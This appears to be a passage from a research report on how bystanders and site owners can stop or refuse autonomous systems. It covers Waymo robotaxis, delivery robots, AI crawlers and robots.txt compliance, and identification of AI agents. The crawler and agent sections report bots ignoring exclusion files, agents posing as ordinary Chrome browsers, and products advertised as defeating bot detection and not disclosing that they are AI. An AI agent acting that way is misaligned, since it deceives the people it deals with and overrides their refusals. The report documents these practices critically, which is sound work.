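The manual override may have failed too. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) quotes a letter to California's transportation secretary in which Lurie wrote that "reports indicated that public safety manual overrides did not work as designed". Lurie was relaying other people's reports, and the quotation does not include the number of failures or their cause. Overrides have worked elsewhere. Live in the Future cites a TechCrunch investigation that found at least six emergencies, up to March 2026,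 in which responders physically took control of Waymos.

For Fleet Week in October 2026, SFMTA announced that robotaxis could not enter San Francisco's northern waterfront from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m., Friday to Sunday, while taxis and Uber could operate as usual. Setting a boundary in advance avoids most of the difficulties of July, since no car has to recognise a gesture and nobody has to reach an operator through an overloaded phone network, but it works only for events scheduled in advance. KQED notes that the mayor has little authority to set standards for these cars in the city, so the exclusion presumably rested on state rules or on the companies' agreement.

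A new California law, SB 1246, will allow local penalties when a robotaxi blocks emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, and will require companies to provide technicians who can attend in person. According to Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, the law takes effect in July 2028 and also requires companies to report their response times, which would begin to fill the gap in the public record. The 30-minute threshold is generous to companies, since even a five-minute delay can be too long in an emergency, and neither blockage in Austin seems to have come close to it.

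### The school buses that Waymo kept passing

American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. The bus driver uses the arm to signal every vehicle on the road to stop, including driverless cars that the bus driver did not commission, and Texas law requires them to obey. In the autumn of 2025, Waymos in Austin repeatedly drove past extended stop arms.

On 20 November, the Austin school district wrote to Waymo's lawyers that the company's cars had committed 19 violations since the start of the school year, about one and a half a week (Austin ISD, 2025). Five occurred after Waymo assured the district in writing on 5 November that software updates were in place. In one, a car passed a school bus moments after a pupil had crossed in front of it, while the pupil was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30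 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law, and asked for confirmation by the end of the day.

Waymo disagreed with the Austin school district's risk assessment and "respectfully declined to stop operating", according to the district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, in WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025). The district had cameras on its buses and could issue citations, but it had no power to take the cars off the road. Schools in Atlanta made a similar request. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Austin repeated its request in January 2026.

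A recall followed the refusal, but the dates suggest that the district's demand was not its main cause. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, had opened an investigation on 17 October after an incident in Georgia. Waymo finished updating the affected cars on 17 November, three days before the district's letter, and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. The recall therefore recorded a software change that Waymo had already made, and the cars kept running during school hours. The district had more leverage through its evidence than through its demand. NHTSA expanded its investigation in response to the Austin incidents, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

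The violations continued. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up pupils. Its software sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The bus driver's signal had worked until someone acting for the company overrode it by mistake. Remote assistance, which had been the remedy at Sixth and Guadalupe, caused this violation.

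Waymo argued that its cars had hit nobody in these incidents and were safer around school buses than human drivers. The comparison had some support, since five human drivers passed the same bus on 12 January. Waymo also cited the district's own figure of more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers, though that total covers vastly more cars. The company may have been right that removing its cars would do little for pupils' safety. But it made that judgement itself, and the people responsible for the pupils could not overrule it.

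It is not yet clear whether the recall worked. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA began a review of the fix, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency had identified came after the November 2025 update, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). A lower incident rate could still produce that result if the count runs well into 2026, because the period after the update would be much longer than the few months before it. The public cannot work out the rate because the total is hidden. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

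### Cones, pedestrians and trapped passengers

Members of the public have stopped robotaxis much more easily than officials have moved them. In July 2023, Safe Street Rebel, a San Francisco group that campaigns against cars, began placing traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise vehicles. A car with a cone on it stayed still with its hazard lights flashing until somebody removed the cone. The protesters needed no account, password or technical knowledge.

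The method exploits a safety feature. A robotaxi must not drive into a person or object in its way, so its software plans a route through space that its sensors show to be clear. Someone can hold a slow-moving car in place by stepping in front of it with enough room for it to brake. A cone on the bonnet also blocks the car, which can't steer round it as it could a cone in the road because the cone moves with it.

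Adam Millard-Ball's *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) models a road crossing as a game of chicken. Pedestrians usually wait for human drivers because a driver may be drunk, distracted or unwilling to brake. If they know that a car will always yield, they can step out whenever they like. Millard-Ball predicted that pedestrians would take priority over driverless cars, which would be slow in busy districts. His prediction comes from a theoretical model that assumes people trust the car to brake.

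Of the five conditions, the cone does well on notice, channel and timing. It has no authority behind it, because the car stops for an obstacle and not for a person's objection. People who use cones also risk punishment, since Waymo called the practice vandalism and said it would report it to the police. The cones did not change the policy the protesters were fighting, and the regulator approved the wider service that August.

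Because the car stops for anyone in front of it, strangers can also keep its passengers from getting away. In 2024, two men in San Francisco stood in front of a Waymo and asked the woman inside for her phone number, and the car stayed where it was. A human taxi driver could have reversed, sounded the horn or driven forward, expecting the men to jump aside.

In May 2026, two vandals attacked a Waymo late at night while Sherman Watson was riding in it. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Watson spent about ten minutes in the immobilised car while the attackers shattered the windscreen. He could not sound the horn or get customer service to move the car. As a paying user, Watson was one of the car's principals, but he had less control over it than a stranger who stops one with a traffic cone. Waymo later refused to give him the video of the attack.

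Letting passengers order the car forward would solve Watson's problem but endanger anyone standing in front of it. A frightened or drunk passenger could injure someone who was only crossing the road. A remote operator who can see through the cameras and reverse the car away from trouble would be a better solution, if the operator responds in well under ten minutes.

### Delivery robots, a mall robot and children

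A stopped robot can endanger a pedestrian who uses a wheelchair. In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a student at the University of Pittsburgh, was crossing a busy road in her wheelchair when she found a delivery robot standing on the kerb ramp at the far side. It did not move as the lights changed, and she had to force her way up the kerb beside it, as she describes in *My Fight With a Sidewalk Robot* (2019). Someone on foot could have stepped round the robot or pushed it aside. Ackerman's public complaint led the university to pause the trial, but the robots returned after their operator, Starship Technologies, made changes.

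A robot that has stopped may also resume before anyone has decided that it should. In July 2016, a security robot made by Knightscope collided with a 16-month-old boy at the Stanford Shopping Center in California. His parents said that it knocked him down, ran over his foot and kept going. Knightscope said that the robot swerved to avoid him, that he ran into it, and that it stopped and resumed its patrol once its path was clear. Even on the company's account, the robot restarted because its sensors showed no obstacle, without anyone having checked whether the boy was hurt. ISO 13850, the emergency-stop standard, rules out such automatic restarts, but a stop that depends on an obstacle ends as soon as the obstacle moves.

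Designers can also make obstacles less effective at stopping a robot. Brščić, Kidokoro, Suehiro and colleagues (2015), in *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots*, observed children in a Japanese shopping mall who persistently blocked a robot's way, and some who kicked or punched it. The researchers built a statistical model of when such abuse was likely and programmed the robot to leave before it began. In a trial in the mall, children abused the robot less. This is a sensible way to protect a robot from children, but it will also make the robot harder to stop for someone with a good reason. The robot's owner decides whether to install the software.

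## Traffic measurements: whether crawlers obey exclusion files

Website owners can refuse automated visitors in advance, whereas someone who meets a delivery robot on a kerb ramp has to deal with it on the spot. Owners publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages each visitor may fetch, and they do not need an account with an AI company to do so. Web servers log requests, so researchers can estimate how often visitors ignore the file. The scattered reports about robotaxis do not allow a similar estimate.

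### How a crawler reads robots.txt

A crawler is a program that visits websites and downloads their pages. In 1994 Martijn Koster, a Dutch software developer, proposed on a mailing list that site operators use a text file to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone. According to Zyte's *75% of the web uses robots.txt*, people in the industry regarded the file as an informal request because it could not block a crawler that ignored it. In 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, turned the convention into a formal specification, RFC 9309, but compliance remained voluntary.

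The file always has the same address on a site, such as example.com/robots.txt. A crawler that follows the standard fetches it before any other page and looks for rules addressed to its own name. This is the name it gives in its user-agent string, the label that a browser or bot attaches to each request. A cookery site might publish these rules:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
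Allow: /drafts/samples/
```

The first line names GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI. Every address on the site begins with a slash, so the rule below that line covers the whole site and GPTBot should not fetch any pages. No rules name Anthropic's ClaudeBot, so it follows the group marked with an asterisk, which applies to all other crawlers. It may fetch the bread recipes but not the drafts. The last two rules both apply to a page under /drafts/samples/, and the longer one takes precedence, so ClaudeBot may fetch it.

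Owners can easily make mistakes in these rules. A crawler that is named in the file ignores the asterisk group, so if the cookery site changed GPTBot's rule to close only its photographs, GPTBot could then read the drafts. Owners also need to know the name each crawler uses. TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025) reports about 45 million requests from a visitor using the name "Google", which did not appear in Google's documentation. An asterisk rule would cover unknown names, but one that closes the whole site also excludes any search engine the owner has not listed separately.

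RFC 9309 also lets a crawler proceed as if there were no restrictions when a site refuses to serve its robots.txt, because the standard treats the file as unavailable. Blocking a crawler from the whole site, including robots.txt, therefore does not count as a refusal under the standard. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026), a census of 10,000 popular websites, found 715 that refused to serve the file. AnswerIndex first counted these sites as barring every crawler, then corrected itself four days later. The correction cut the share of sites barring GPTBot from 25.2 to 16.8 per cent.

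If a crawler skips this procedure, the server will still deliver pages that robots.txt disallows, unless the owner has installed separate software to block the crawler. Robots.txt provides a channel, which is one of the five conditions for countermand power, but any authority has to come from elsewhere, such as the courts.

### Training crawlers, search crawlers and fetches for a user

AI companies send programs to websites for several purposes and usually give each program its own name. Training crawlers collect text and images for building models. Search crawlers index pages so that a chatbot can find and cite them later. User-triggered fetchers open a page when somebody asks a chatbot a question that needs it. The table takes its names from *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) and TollBit, and its policies from PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached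 disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026).

| Operator | Training | Search | User-triggered fetcher | Stated policy on user-triggered fetches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User | robots.txt may not apply |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User | follows robots.txt |
| Google | Google-Extended (a name for rules, not a separate crawler) | Googlebot | Google-Agent | generally ignores robots.txt |
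| Perplexity | none listed | PerplexityBot | Perplexity-User | generally ignores robots.txt |

All four companies say that their training and search crawlers follow the file, but they disagree about pages fetched at a user's request. OpenAI used to promise that ChatGPT-User would comply as well, but removed the promise from its documentation on 9 December 2025. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*, OpenAI's explanation is that the user initiates the visit. The edit meant that website owners' existing rules against ChatGPT-User lost their force.

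The argument for this exception is that someone who asks ChatGPT to read a recipe is making the request herself, just as she would by opening the page in Chrome, and nobody expects Chrome to check robots.txt first. Koster's proposal concerned programs that roam the web by themselves, and Liu and colleagues agree that the standard does not clearly cover a fetch that a user triggers.

The two visits differ for the website owner because a reader in Chrome sees the advertisements and may open another page, while a chatbot usually returns a summary. TollBit calculated in 2025 that AI applications fetched pages 135 times for every visitor they sent to a publisher. An owner who names "ChatGPT-User" in the exclusion file has also made clear which agent she is refusing. The exception lets the user's wishes outweigh the owner's refusal, and the company that serves the user decides when it applies.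 It is easier to defend for a tool that reads a page aloud to a blind user than for one that makes visiting the page unnecessary.

### Who publishes exclusions

News organisations use robots.txt against AI crawlers far more than most websites do. The marketing company BuzzStream found that 79 per cent of 100 leading British and American news sites barred at least one training crawler, according to Search Engine Journal's *Most Major News Publishers Block AI Training & Retrieval Bots*. AnswerIndex found that 16.8 per cent of popular websites of all kinds barred GPTBot.

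*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared news sites by reliability, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a valid robots.txt, 60.0 per cent of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, against 9.1 per cent of misinformation sites. The reputable sites named 15.5 AI crawlers on average and the misinformation sites fewer than one. The gap has widened quickly. In September 2023, only 23 per cent of reputable sites barred an AI crawler.

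Part of the difference may be due to popularity rather than reliability. The reputable sites are more often popular, as Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues point out, and popular sites can afford staff to maintain exclusion files. If crawlers obey the refusals, the text that AI companies can freely collect will contain less good journalism and proportionately more misinformation. Liu and colleagues found popular misinformation sites among the 79 websites that explicitly allowed GPTBot.

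A large publisher can also use an exclusion as a bargaining position. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 of the popular sites that Liu and colleagues tracked removed their restrictions on GPTBot. Many belonged to companies that had agreed to license their content to OpenAI, including Condé Nast and the owner of Stack Overflow. These publishers had enough content of value to OpenAI to make a negotiation worthwhile.

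Individual artists are in a much weaker position. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists recruited through professional networks and found that 59 per cent had never heard of robots.txt. After reading a short explanation, three-quarters of that group said they would probably use it. Over 97 per cent of all 203 wanted a way to keep crawlers off their sites.

Many artists who know about robots.txt cannot edit it. Liu and colleagues looked at 1,182 artists' websites and found that more than 78 per cent used one of eight hosting services. Only one of the eight, the paid version of Wix, let customers edit robots.txt directly, and none of its customers in the sample had done so. When the researchers tried editing the file there, they found the interface confusing. ArtStation, which hosted about a fifth of the artists, offered no control over the file. Carbonmade barred GPTBot and Common Crawl's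 CCBot for all its customers by default.

Squarespace customers could refuse by pressing a button, but only 49 of its 293 artists, or 17 per cent, had done so, far below the share who said in the survey that they wanted to refuse. The survey may have attracted artists who were already worried about AI, and people often don't do what they say they will. But many Squarespace customers probably didn't know about the button. Squarespace told those who found it that "your site won't be scanned to train AI models", although pressing it only added crawlers' names to robots.txt.

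### Compliance tests on researchers' own sites

Liu and colleagues tested which crawlers obey exclusion files by building two small websites that barred AI crawlers. One site's file used an asterisk rule, and the other's listed each crawler by name. They linked to the sites from other pages and recorded every request from September 2024 to March 2025. They identified visitors by user-agent string and checked the network addresses the requests came from.

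Nine AI crawlers visited the site unprompted. Seven obeyed its robots.txt file, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot, CCBot and the crawlers of Amazon, Apple and Meta. Bytespider, run by TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, fetched the file but still fetched the pages it disallowed. ChatGPT-User visited once without reading the file. The researchers could not explain the visit, since none of them had asked ChatGPT a question about the site.

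The researchers also tested fetchers directly in November 2024 by asking chatbots to open the forbidden pages. The built-in assistants of ChatGPT and Meta read robots.txt and stopped. But ChatGPT's store also offered thousands of add-on apps made by other companies, and the researchers identified 23 separate fetchers used by these apps. Only one complied. Twenty never requested the file, another usually didn't, and a bug kept the last from complying.

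The design is strong because the researchers knew what each site prohibited and could see every request. It cannot test crawlers that never visited. A crawler disguised as Chrome would have looked like a human reader, so the test provides little evidence about operators who disguise their crawlers. The sites also contained only basic text and images, which no AI company would be tempted to take against the owner's wishes. The results for training crawlers are still encouraging, but the result for ChatGPT's fetcher dates from a year before OpenAI changed its policy.

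According to a short summary by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, Kim and colleagues (2025) found moderate compliance among AI bots and traced some of the violations to spoofing, in which one bot uses another's name. Spoofing can lead people to blame a company for requests its bot didn't make. Researchers can detect it by comparing a request's network address with the addresses the named company publishes, but Anthropic did not publish any at the time of Liu and colleagues' study.

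Even when a crawler obeys an exclusion file, the file affects only future visits. TollBit built a page showing a code that changed every second and repeatedly asked chatbots to read it. ChatGPT answered from a stored copy for about 30 minutes before fetching the page again. Claude was still returning its first copy when the test ended after 16 days. TollBit had not barred any bots from this page, so neither company broke a rule. But an owner who added an exclusion on the second day would presumably not have removed the copy Claude was using, and she could not remove her pages from a model already trained on them.

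### TollBit's figures and why they rose

TollBit's reports on publishers' traffic are the best-known evidence that compliance is getting worse. The company counted a bypass whenever an AI bot requested a page that robots.txt closed to it. In the last quarter of 2024, 3.3 per cent of AI bot requests were bypasses. The share reached 13.26 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 and 30 per cent in the last quarter of that year, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*. WIRED, however, reported more than 13 per cent for the last quarter of 2025. If that is the comparable figure, the share barely changed after the middle of the year.

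TollBit sells publishers tools to block bots or charge them for access, so it gains from figures that make robots.txt look useless. Its customers also have a particular interest in controlling bots. Neither fact makes the counts wrong, and with access to thousands of publishers' logs, TollBit can see much more than researchers with two small websites.

The larger problem is that the share can rise without any bot behaving worse. If a fetcher ignores robots.txt completely and requests 1,000 pages, 100 of which owners have closed to it, its bypass rate is 10 per cent. If owners then close another 200 of the pages, the rate rises to 30 per cent even though the fetcher behaves the same. TollBit's customers did extend their exclusions in this period.

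The mix of bots also changed. Between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, training crawls fell by around 15 per cent, while fetches made to answer users' questions rose by around 33 per cent. Fetchers are the least likely bots to obey exclusion files, so this shift alone would have raised the bypass rate. In the fourth quarter, 42 per cent of ChatGPT-User's scrapes were of sites that had explicitly barred it. OpenAI withdrew its promise to comply three weeks before the quarter ended, too late to explain most of these scrapes unless they were heavily concentrated in December.

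In the first half of 2026, about 15 per cent of the page fetchers that TollBit identified on European sites reached pages that the sites had closed to them, according to Search Engine Journal. This is apparently a share of fetchers, while the 30 per cent for late 2025 was a share of requests, so the lower figure does not show that compliance improved. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot each reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that named them in their exclusion files.

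A low number of bypasses is not necessarily a sign of good behaviour either, because a bypass can occur only at a site that bars the bot. Just 9 per cent of the European sites barred Claude-User, compared with 26 per cent in North America.

TollBit also found that bots ignored the median European site's exclusions nearly three times as often as a North American site's. Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds* reports that only 456 of the 3,906 publishers in the sample were European, and that the mix of TollBit's customers may have affected the result. Cloudflare and DataDome, which also sell bot controls, did not find the same regional pattern in scraping volume. Their comparisons did not measure compliance, but they are a reason to be cautious about applying TollBit's averages to the whole web.

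### Agents that look like people

All of these measurements miss bots that don't identify themselves. Perplexity's browser Comet contains an agent that can carry out tasks on websites, and TollBit found that its requests looked like they came from Chrome on the user's own computer. A site owner who wants to refuse this agent has no name to put in robots.txt. She also cannot tell from the log that an agent has visited, so she lacks notice, the first condition of countermand power.

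Other developers hire outside companies to fetch pages for them, and some of these companies advertise that they can defeat bot detection. This may make compliance with exclusion files appear to improve when it has not. Requests under Perplexity's own bot names fell by 19 per cent in one quarter of 2025. TollBit suggested that the company might have moved to outside scrapers or disguised bots, but the drop could also have occurred because fewer people were using Perplexity.

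Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than a fifth of web domains, has accused Perplexity of changing network addresses and posing as an ordinary browser to get around exclusions, according to Search Engine Journal's article on news publishers. Perplexity disputed this. Outsiders can do little to settle the dispute, because the evidence is in traffic data held by the two companies, which have opposing interests.

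### Blocking at the server

Website owners can configure their servers to refuse AI bots rather than rely on the bots to obey robots.txt. Liu and colleagues tested for this by visiting 10,000 popular sites as an ordinary browser and then under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. About 14 per cent of the sites treated the crawler names differently, usually by returning an error. Only 35 of these 1,433 sites had also barred the two crawlers by name in robots.txt, so studies that look only at that file miss many sites that refuse crawlers.

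A server block lets a site owner refuse a bot whether or not its operator agrees, but it stops only the bots it can identify. A bot that gives its name as Chrome gets past a block based on names, and detecting it requires more advanced tools, which most owners have to buy from a company like Cloudflare.

These companies then make many of the decisions. When Liu and colleagues tested Cloudflare's one-click option for blocking AI bots, Cloudflare had not published a list of the bots it covered. The researchers had to try hundreds of names to find that it blocked 17 AI bots. Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has blocked training crawlers and user-triggered agents by default on pages with advertisements, for domains that newly join its service. PPC Land says operators cannot decline to honour this control, but that is true only of bots that Cloudflare recognises, and disguised ones may get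 through.

Blocking is least useful against Google, because Googlebot collects pages for both the search engine and AI. A site owner who blocks it disappears from Google's search results. To stay in the results but refuse AI training, she has to disallow Google-Extended in robots.txt and trust Google to comply. TollBit notes that even this does not keep her pages out of the AI summaries Google shows above its search results.

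### Proposed replacements

Robots.txt can close a page to a named crawler, but it cannot specify what a visitor may do with the page afterwards. Several newer signals are meant to fill this gap. The art website DeviantArt proposed a "noai" tag that marks a page as off limits for training, but Liu and colleagues found it on only 17 of 10,000 popular sites. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, tracks others in its project *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, including a tag publishers use to reserve their rights over text and data mining, and a line in robots.txt that links to licence terms.

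The IETF set up a working group in 2025 to agree on a common vocabulary for such preferences. Site owners could then refuse a use, such as training, to all bots without having to learn each new bot's name. Marro and colleagues (2026) go further with permission manifests, files in which a site states which actions an agent may take there. A shop could allow agents to search its catalogue but not to place orders, a distinction that robots.txt cannot express well.

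More precise requests may improve compliance by willing operators who are unsure what the site owner wants. They also weaken the excuse that robots.txt was never meant for agents. But an operator can ignore a detailed manifest as easily as a one-line refusal.

Cloudflare has added a field called "use" to its version of robots.txt. The field has three levels, which allow a visitor to interact with the page but store nothing, to index it and quote it with a link, or to reproduce it in full. Cloudflare says that bots that abuse the signal will lose their status as verified visitors across its network. This gives operators a reason to comply, since they could lose access to a fifth of web domains. It also means that a private company decides who has broken the rules and can change those rules, much as OpenAI changed its policy on ChatGPT-User.

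### What refusing costs

A website should in principle lose little by refusing a training crawler. Cloudflare found that these crawlers typically send much less traffic back to websites than search engines. Blocking them also reduces server load, and Liu and colleagues cite anecdotal reports of AI crawlers overwhelming smaller sites.

Refusing a search crawler has a more obvious drawback, because a site that bars OAI-SearchBot will not appear in ChatGPT's search answers, though it may still show up as a plain link. It is hard to call this a punishment, since OpenAI can't quote a page it has agreed not to read. But some owners give up their place in ChatGPT's answers by accident when they bar every bot connected to AI, and ChatGPT-User may still fetch their pages.

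The only estimate of the overall loss to publishers from blocking AI crawlers comes from researchers at Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School. They found that news publishers who barred the crawlers through robots.txt lost about 7 per cent of their weekly traffic within six weeks, PPC Land reports. The decline appeared in data on people's browsing, so fewer bot visits cannot be the whole explanation.

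A fall of 7 per cent is surprisingly large. TollBit found that AI applications supplied only 0.102 per cent of publishers' referrals in the second quarter of 2025, so losing all of those visits could not explain it. People who see a newspaper mentioned in a chatbot's answer may visit it later without clicking the link, and those visits would not be counted as referrals from the chatbot. Alternatively, publishers who barred crawlers may have differed from the others in ways that would have reduced their traffic even without the bar. The study covered news publishers, and an artist whose clients come by recommendation might lose nothing by barring crawlers.

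For a newspaper that depends on advertising, a loss of 7 per cent would be a serious reason to let the crawlers in. The fifth condition, that refusing carries no penalty, would then fail even if no AI company meant to punish anyone. Google has the most power to make refusal expensive, because it sent publishers 831 visitors for every one from an AI application, according to TollBit.

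## Audits of deployed agents: identification and disclosure

Website owners cannot name a disguised agent in robots.txt. Similarly, people who receive calls, e-mails or orders from an agent cannot refuse it if they think it is a person, or complain to its owner if they cannot find out who that is.

Suppose an agent telephones a restaurant and books a table for eight. If the staff know the caller is an AI, they can decide whether to keep talking to it. If they know which agent it is, they can block it or report a fault to its developer. If they know whom it acts for, they can charge that customer when nobody turns up. An agent may reveal one of these facts without the others. It might say it is an automated assistant without saying who sent it, or give the customer's name without saying it is an AI.

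### What 30 products disclose

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Staufer, Feng and colleagues reviewed 30 prominent agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. They asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for lists of agents, which gave them 95 candidates, and compared these with existing directories. To qualify, a product had to pursue broad goals with little supervision, make at least three tool calls by itself, change something outside the conversation and handle many kinds of task. It also had to be open to the public and usable without programming skills. Finally, the product had to attract many searches or many stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, or its developer had to be worth at least $1 billion or appear on one of several lists of important AI companies.

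Twelve of the 30 were chat applications, such as ChatGPT Agent. Five, such as Perplexity's Comet, worked mainly by operating a browser, computer or phone. The other 13, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio, were platforms on which businesses build their own agents.

Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each product from its documentation, website, demonstrations and policies. Each coded particular fields for every product, so that one person's standard applied to each field, and at least one colleague reviewed every entry. They found discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 entries and settled them by discussion. The table gives their findings on identification and conduct on the web.

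| Finding | Products (of 30) |
|---|---|
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that it is an AI | 21 |
| Supports watermarks on the media it generates | 3 |
| Publishes a stable user-agent string and network addresses | 7 |
| Uses a Chrome-like user-agent string and home or local network addresses | 6 |
| Signs its web requests | 1 |
| States that its crawlers respect robots.txt | 6 |
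| Makes no clear statement about its conduct on the web | 16 |

Some developers advertise disguise as a feature. Browser Use, for example, says its agent can get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human". Disguise can help users, because many sites block anything that looks automated, and an agent that identifies itself may fail at an errand its user could lawfully do by hand. But it also prevents site owners from deciding whether to allow agents.

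In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer claims that website operators can no longer tell a human visitor from a legitimate agent or a scraper. This is true of the disguised products but too strong in general, since seven of the 30 products publish details that a site can check.

Developers of agent platforms for businesses generally leave disclosure to their customers, so a company that builds a sales agent on such a platform decides whether to tell the people it contacts that they are dealing with an AI agent. The company may not know about any duty to disclose this, and it has little reason to do so voluntarily if it expects disclosure to reduce sales.

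Twenty of the 30 products have a documented way for the user to pause or stop the agent. Staufer and colleagues did not include a field for whether anyone else could do so.

### What public documents cannot show

The researchers did not test how any of the agents behaved. The figure of 21 is the number of products for which they found no published default on disclosure. An agent might still identify itself as an AI without a written policy, or fail to do so despite having one. Staufer and colleagues blur this distinction between policy and behaviour when they summarise the result as most agents not disclosing their AI nature by default.

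The entry for Anthropic's Claude Code cites a usage policy that forbids customers to use Claude to convince someone that they are talking to a human. This evidence is indirect, because a rule for customers doesn't establish what the agent tells a stranger. A researcher could find out by having each agent write to a colleague who has agreed to take part, and recording whether the agent identifies itself unprompted and whether it does so when asked.

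The developers did little to fill the gaps. The researchers sent them draft entries on 12 December 2025 and gave them about four weeks to reply. About 23 per cent responded in some form, but they commented substantively on only four of the 30 products. The researchers used these comments to correct the entries and kept the correspondence confidential, so nobody else can see what the developers disputed. If a developer didn't reply, that doesn't confirm the findings, especially as the deadline fell just after the Christmas holidays.

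The review covered only general-purpose products. It therefore excluded agents built for one kind of work, which probably include many of the programs that phone outsiders to sell things or collect debts. The review also predates the European disclosure duties that began to apply in August 2026, so some developers may have changed their practice since.

### How an agent signs its requests

Sites can check a bot's name against its network address, but many agents run on rented cloud servers whose addresses pass from one customer to another. Web Bot Auth, a protocol under development at the IETF, uses digital signatures instead. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current draft. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google.

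The protocol works as follows:

1. The agent's operator generates two matching keys, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that anyone may see.
2. The operator publishes the public key in a directory, normally a file at a standard address on its own website.
3. When the agent requests a page, its software uses the private key to sign some details of the request. These must include the site it is visiting, the times at which the signature was created and expires, and the web address that leads to the directory.
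4. The site fetches the directory, unless it already has a copy, and finds the public key that the request refers to.
5. The site checks the signature against that key and then applies its own policy, which may be to admit the agent, slow it down or block it.

The agent's software uses a private key *k* to sign the details *m*, producing a signature *s* = Sign(*k*, *m*). The site uses the matching public key *K* to compute Verify(*K*, *m*, *s*), which fails if anyone has changed a signed detail or used another key. A company such as Cloudflare can do this check for its customers, so a small site doesn't need to write any software.

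A valid signature proves that someone who holds a key listed at a particular web address signed those details. Meunier and Major state that it does not prove who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anybody authorised the request. The protocol also does not identify the user. If a ticket tout and a father buying two seats sent the same company's agent to a box office, both requests would carry that company's signature.

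The agent's purpose is also missing by default. An operator may add a signed statement of purpose, but the signature proves only who made the statement. If an agent claims to be fetching a page for one reader and its operator keeps the page for training, the signature is still valid.

The identification has weaknesses too. An agent may sign the name of the site without the address of the page. Anyone who copies such a request can reuse the signature for other pages and actions on the same site until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures last no more than 24 hours. If someone steals the private key, the operator can remove the matching public key from the directory, but sites will go on accepting signatures made with the stolen key until they refresh their copies of the directory. An operator with a bad reputation can also abandon its address and start again under a new one.

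The largest gap is that signing is voluntary, so signatures let a site recognise only the agents that choose to identify themselves. Most web requests, including nearly all those from people, are unsigned, so a site cannot treat a missing signature as a sign of a disguised bot. But once an operator signs all of its traffic, a site can dismiss unsigned requests that claim to come from that operator.

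At the end of 2025, ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 products in the Index that signed its requests. By autumn 2026, according to Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*, Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, also signed requests by default. According to the same directory, Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai, which host or protect many websites, checked signatures by then. Lumar, which sells website analysis tools, still calls the protocol niche on the open web. The IETF's working group adopted its first draft only in September 2026, after these companies had started using earlier versions.

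### IDs for individual agents

A signature typically leads to a company that may be running millions of agents. Someone with a complaint about one of them needs a way to identify it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt, Wills and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running instance, such as a single chat session, its own identifier, which the people dealing with it could use to look up linked information. One of the paper's reasons is that people may not know whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system.

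The restaurant could then report the exact agent that booked the table without knowing the user's name, and the company could find the agent's records and its user. This would give outsiders much of the notice they lack and the start of a way to reach the company, though someone there would still have to answer the report and be willing to act on it.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) propose that digital identity wallets could hold certificates showing who an agent is and what it is authorised to do. A shop could then check that a purchasing agent has a company's permission to spend its money, which a Web Bot Auth signature cannot show.

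### Rivals and tracking

Identification can also strengthen companies that are already powerful. A large marketplace that runs its own shopping agent could use signatures to identify and block competing agents. Sites without time to judge every newcomer may admit a short list of well-known signers and block the rest. Cloudflare would also gain influence, since it helps write the protocol, checks the signatures and sells the tools that act on them.

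Singh (2026) raised a practical version of this concern in a July proposal to the IETF. The drafts then assumed that every operator would host its own directory of keys, although individuals and small organisations run many agents. The September draft lets an operator publish keys at an ordinary web address, including one on somebody else's server, and doesn't require the agent and the site to have a prior relationship. A hobbyist can therefore sign requests as validly as OpenAI, but a site that doesn't know her may still refuse them.

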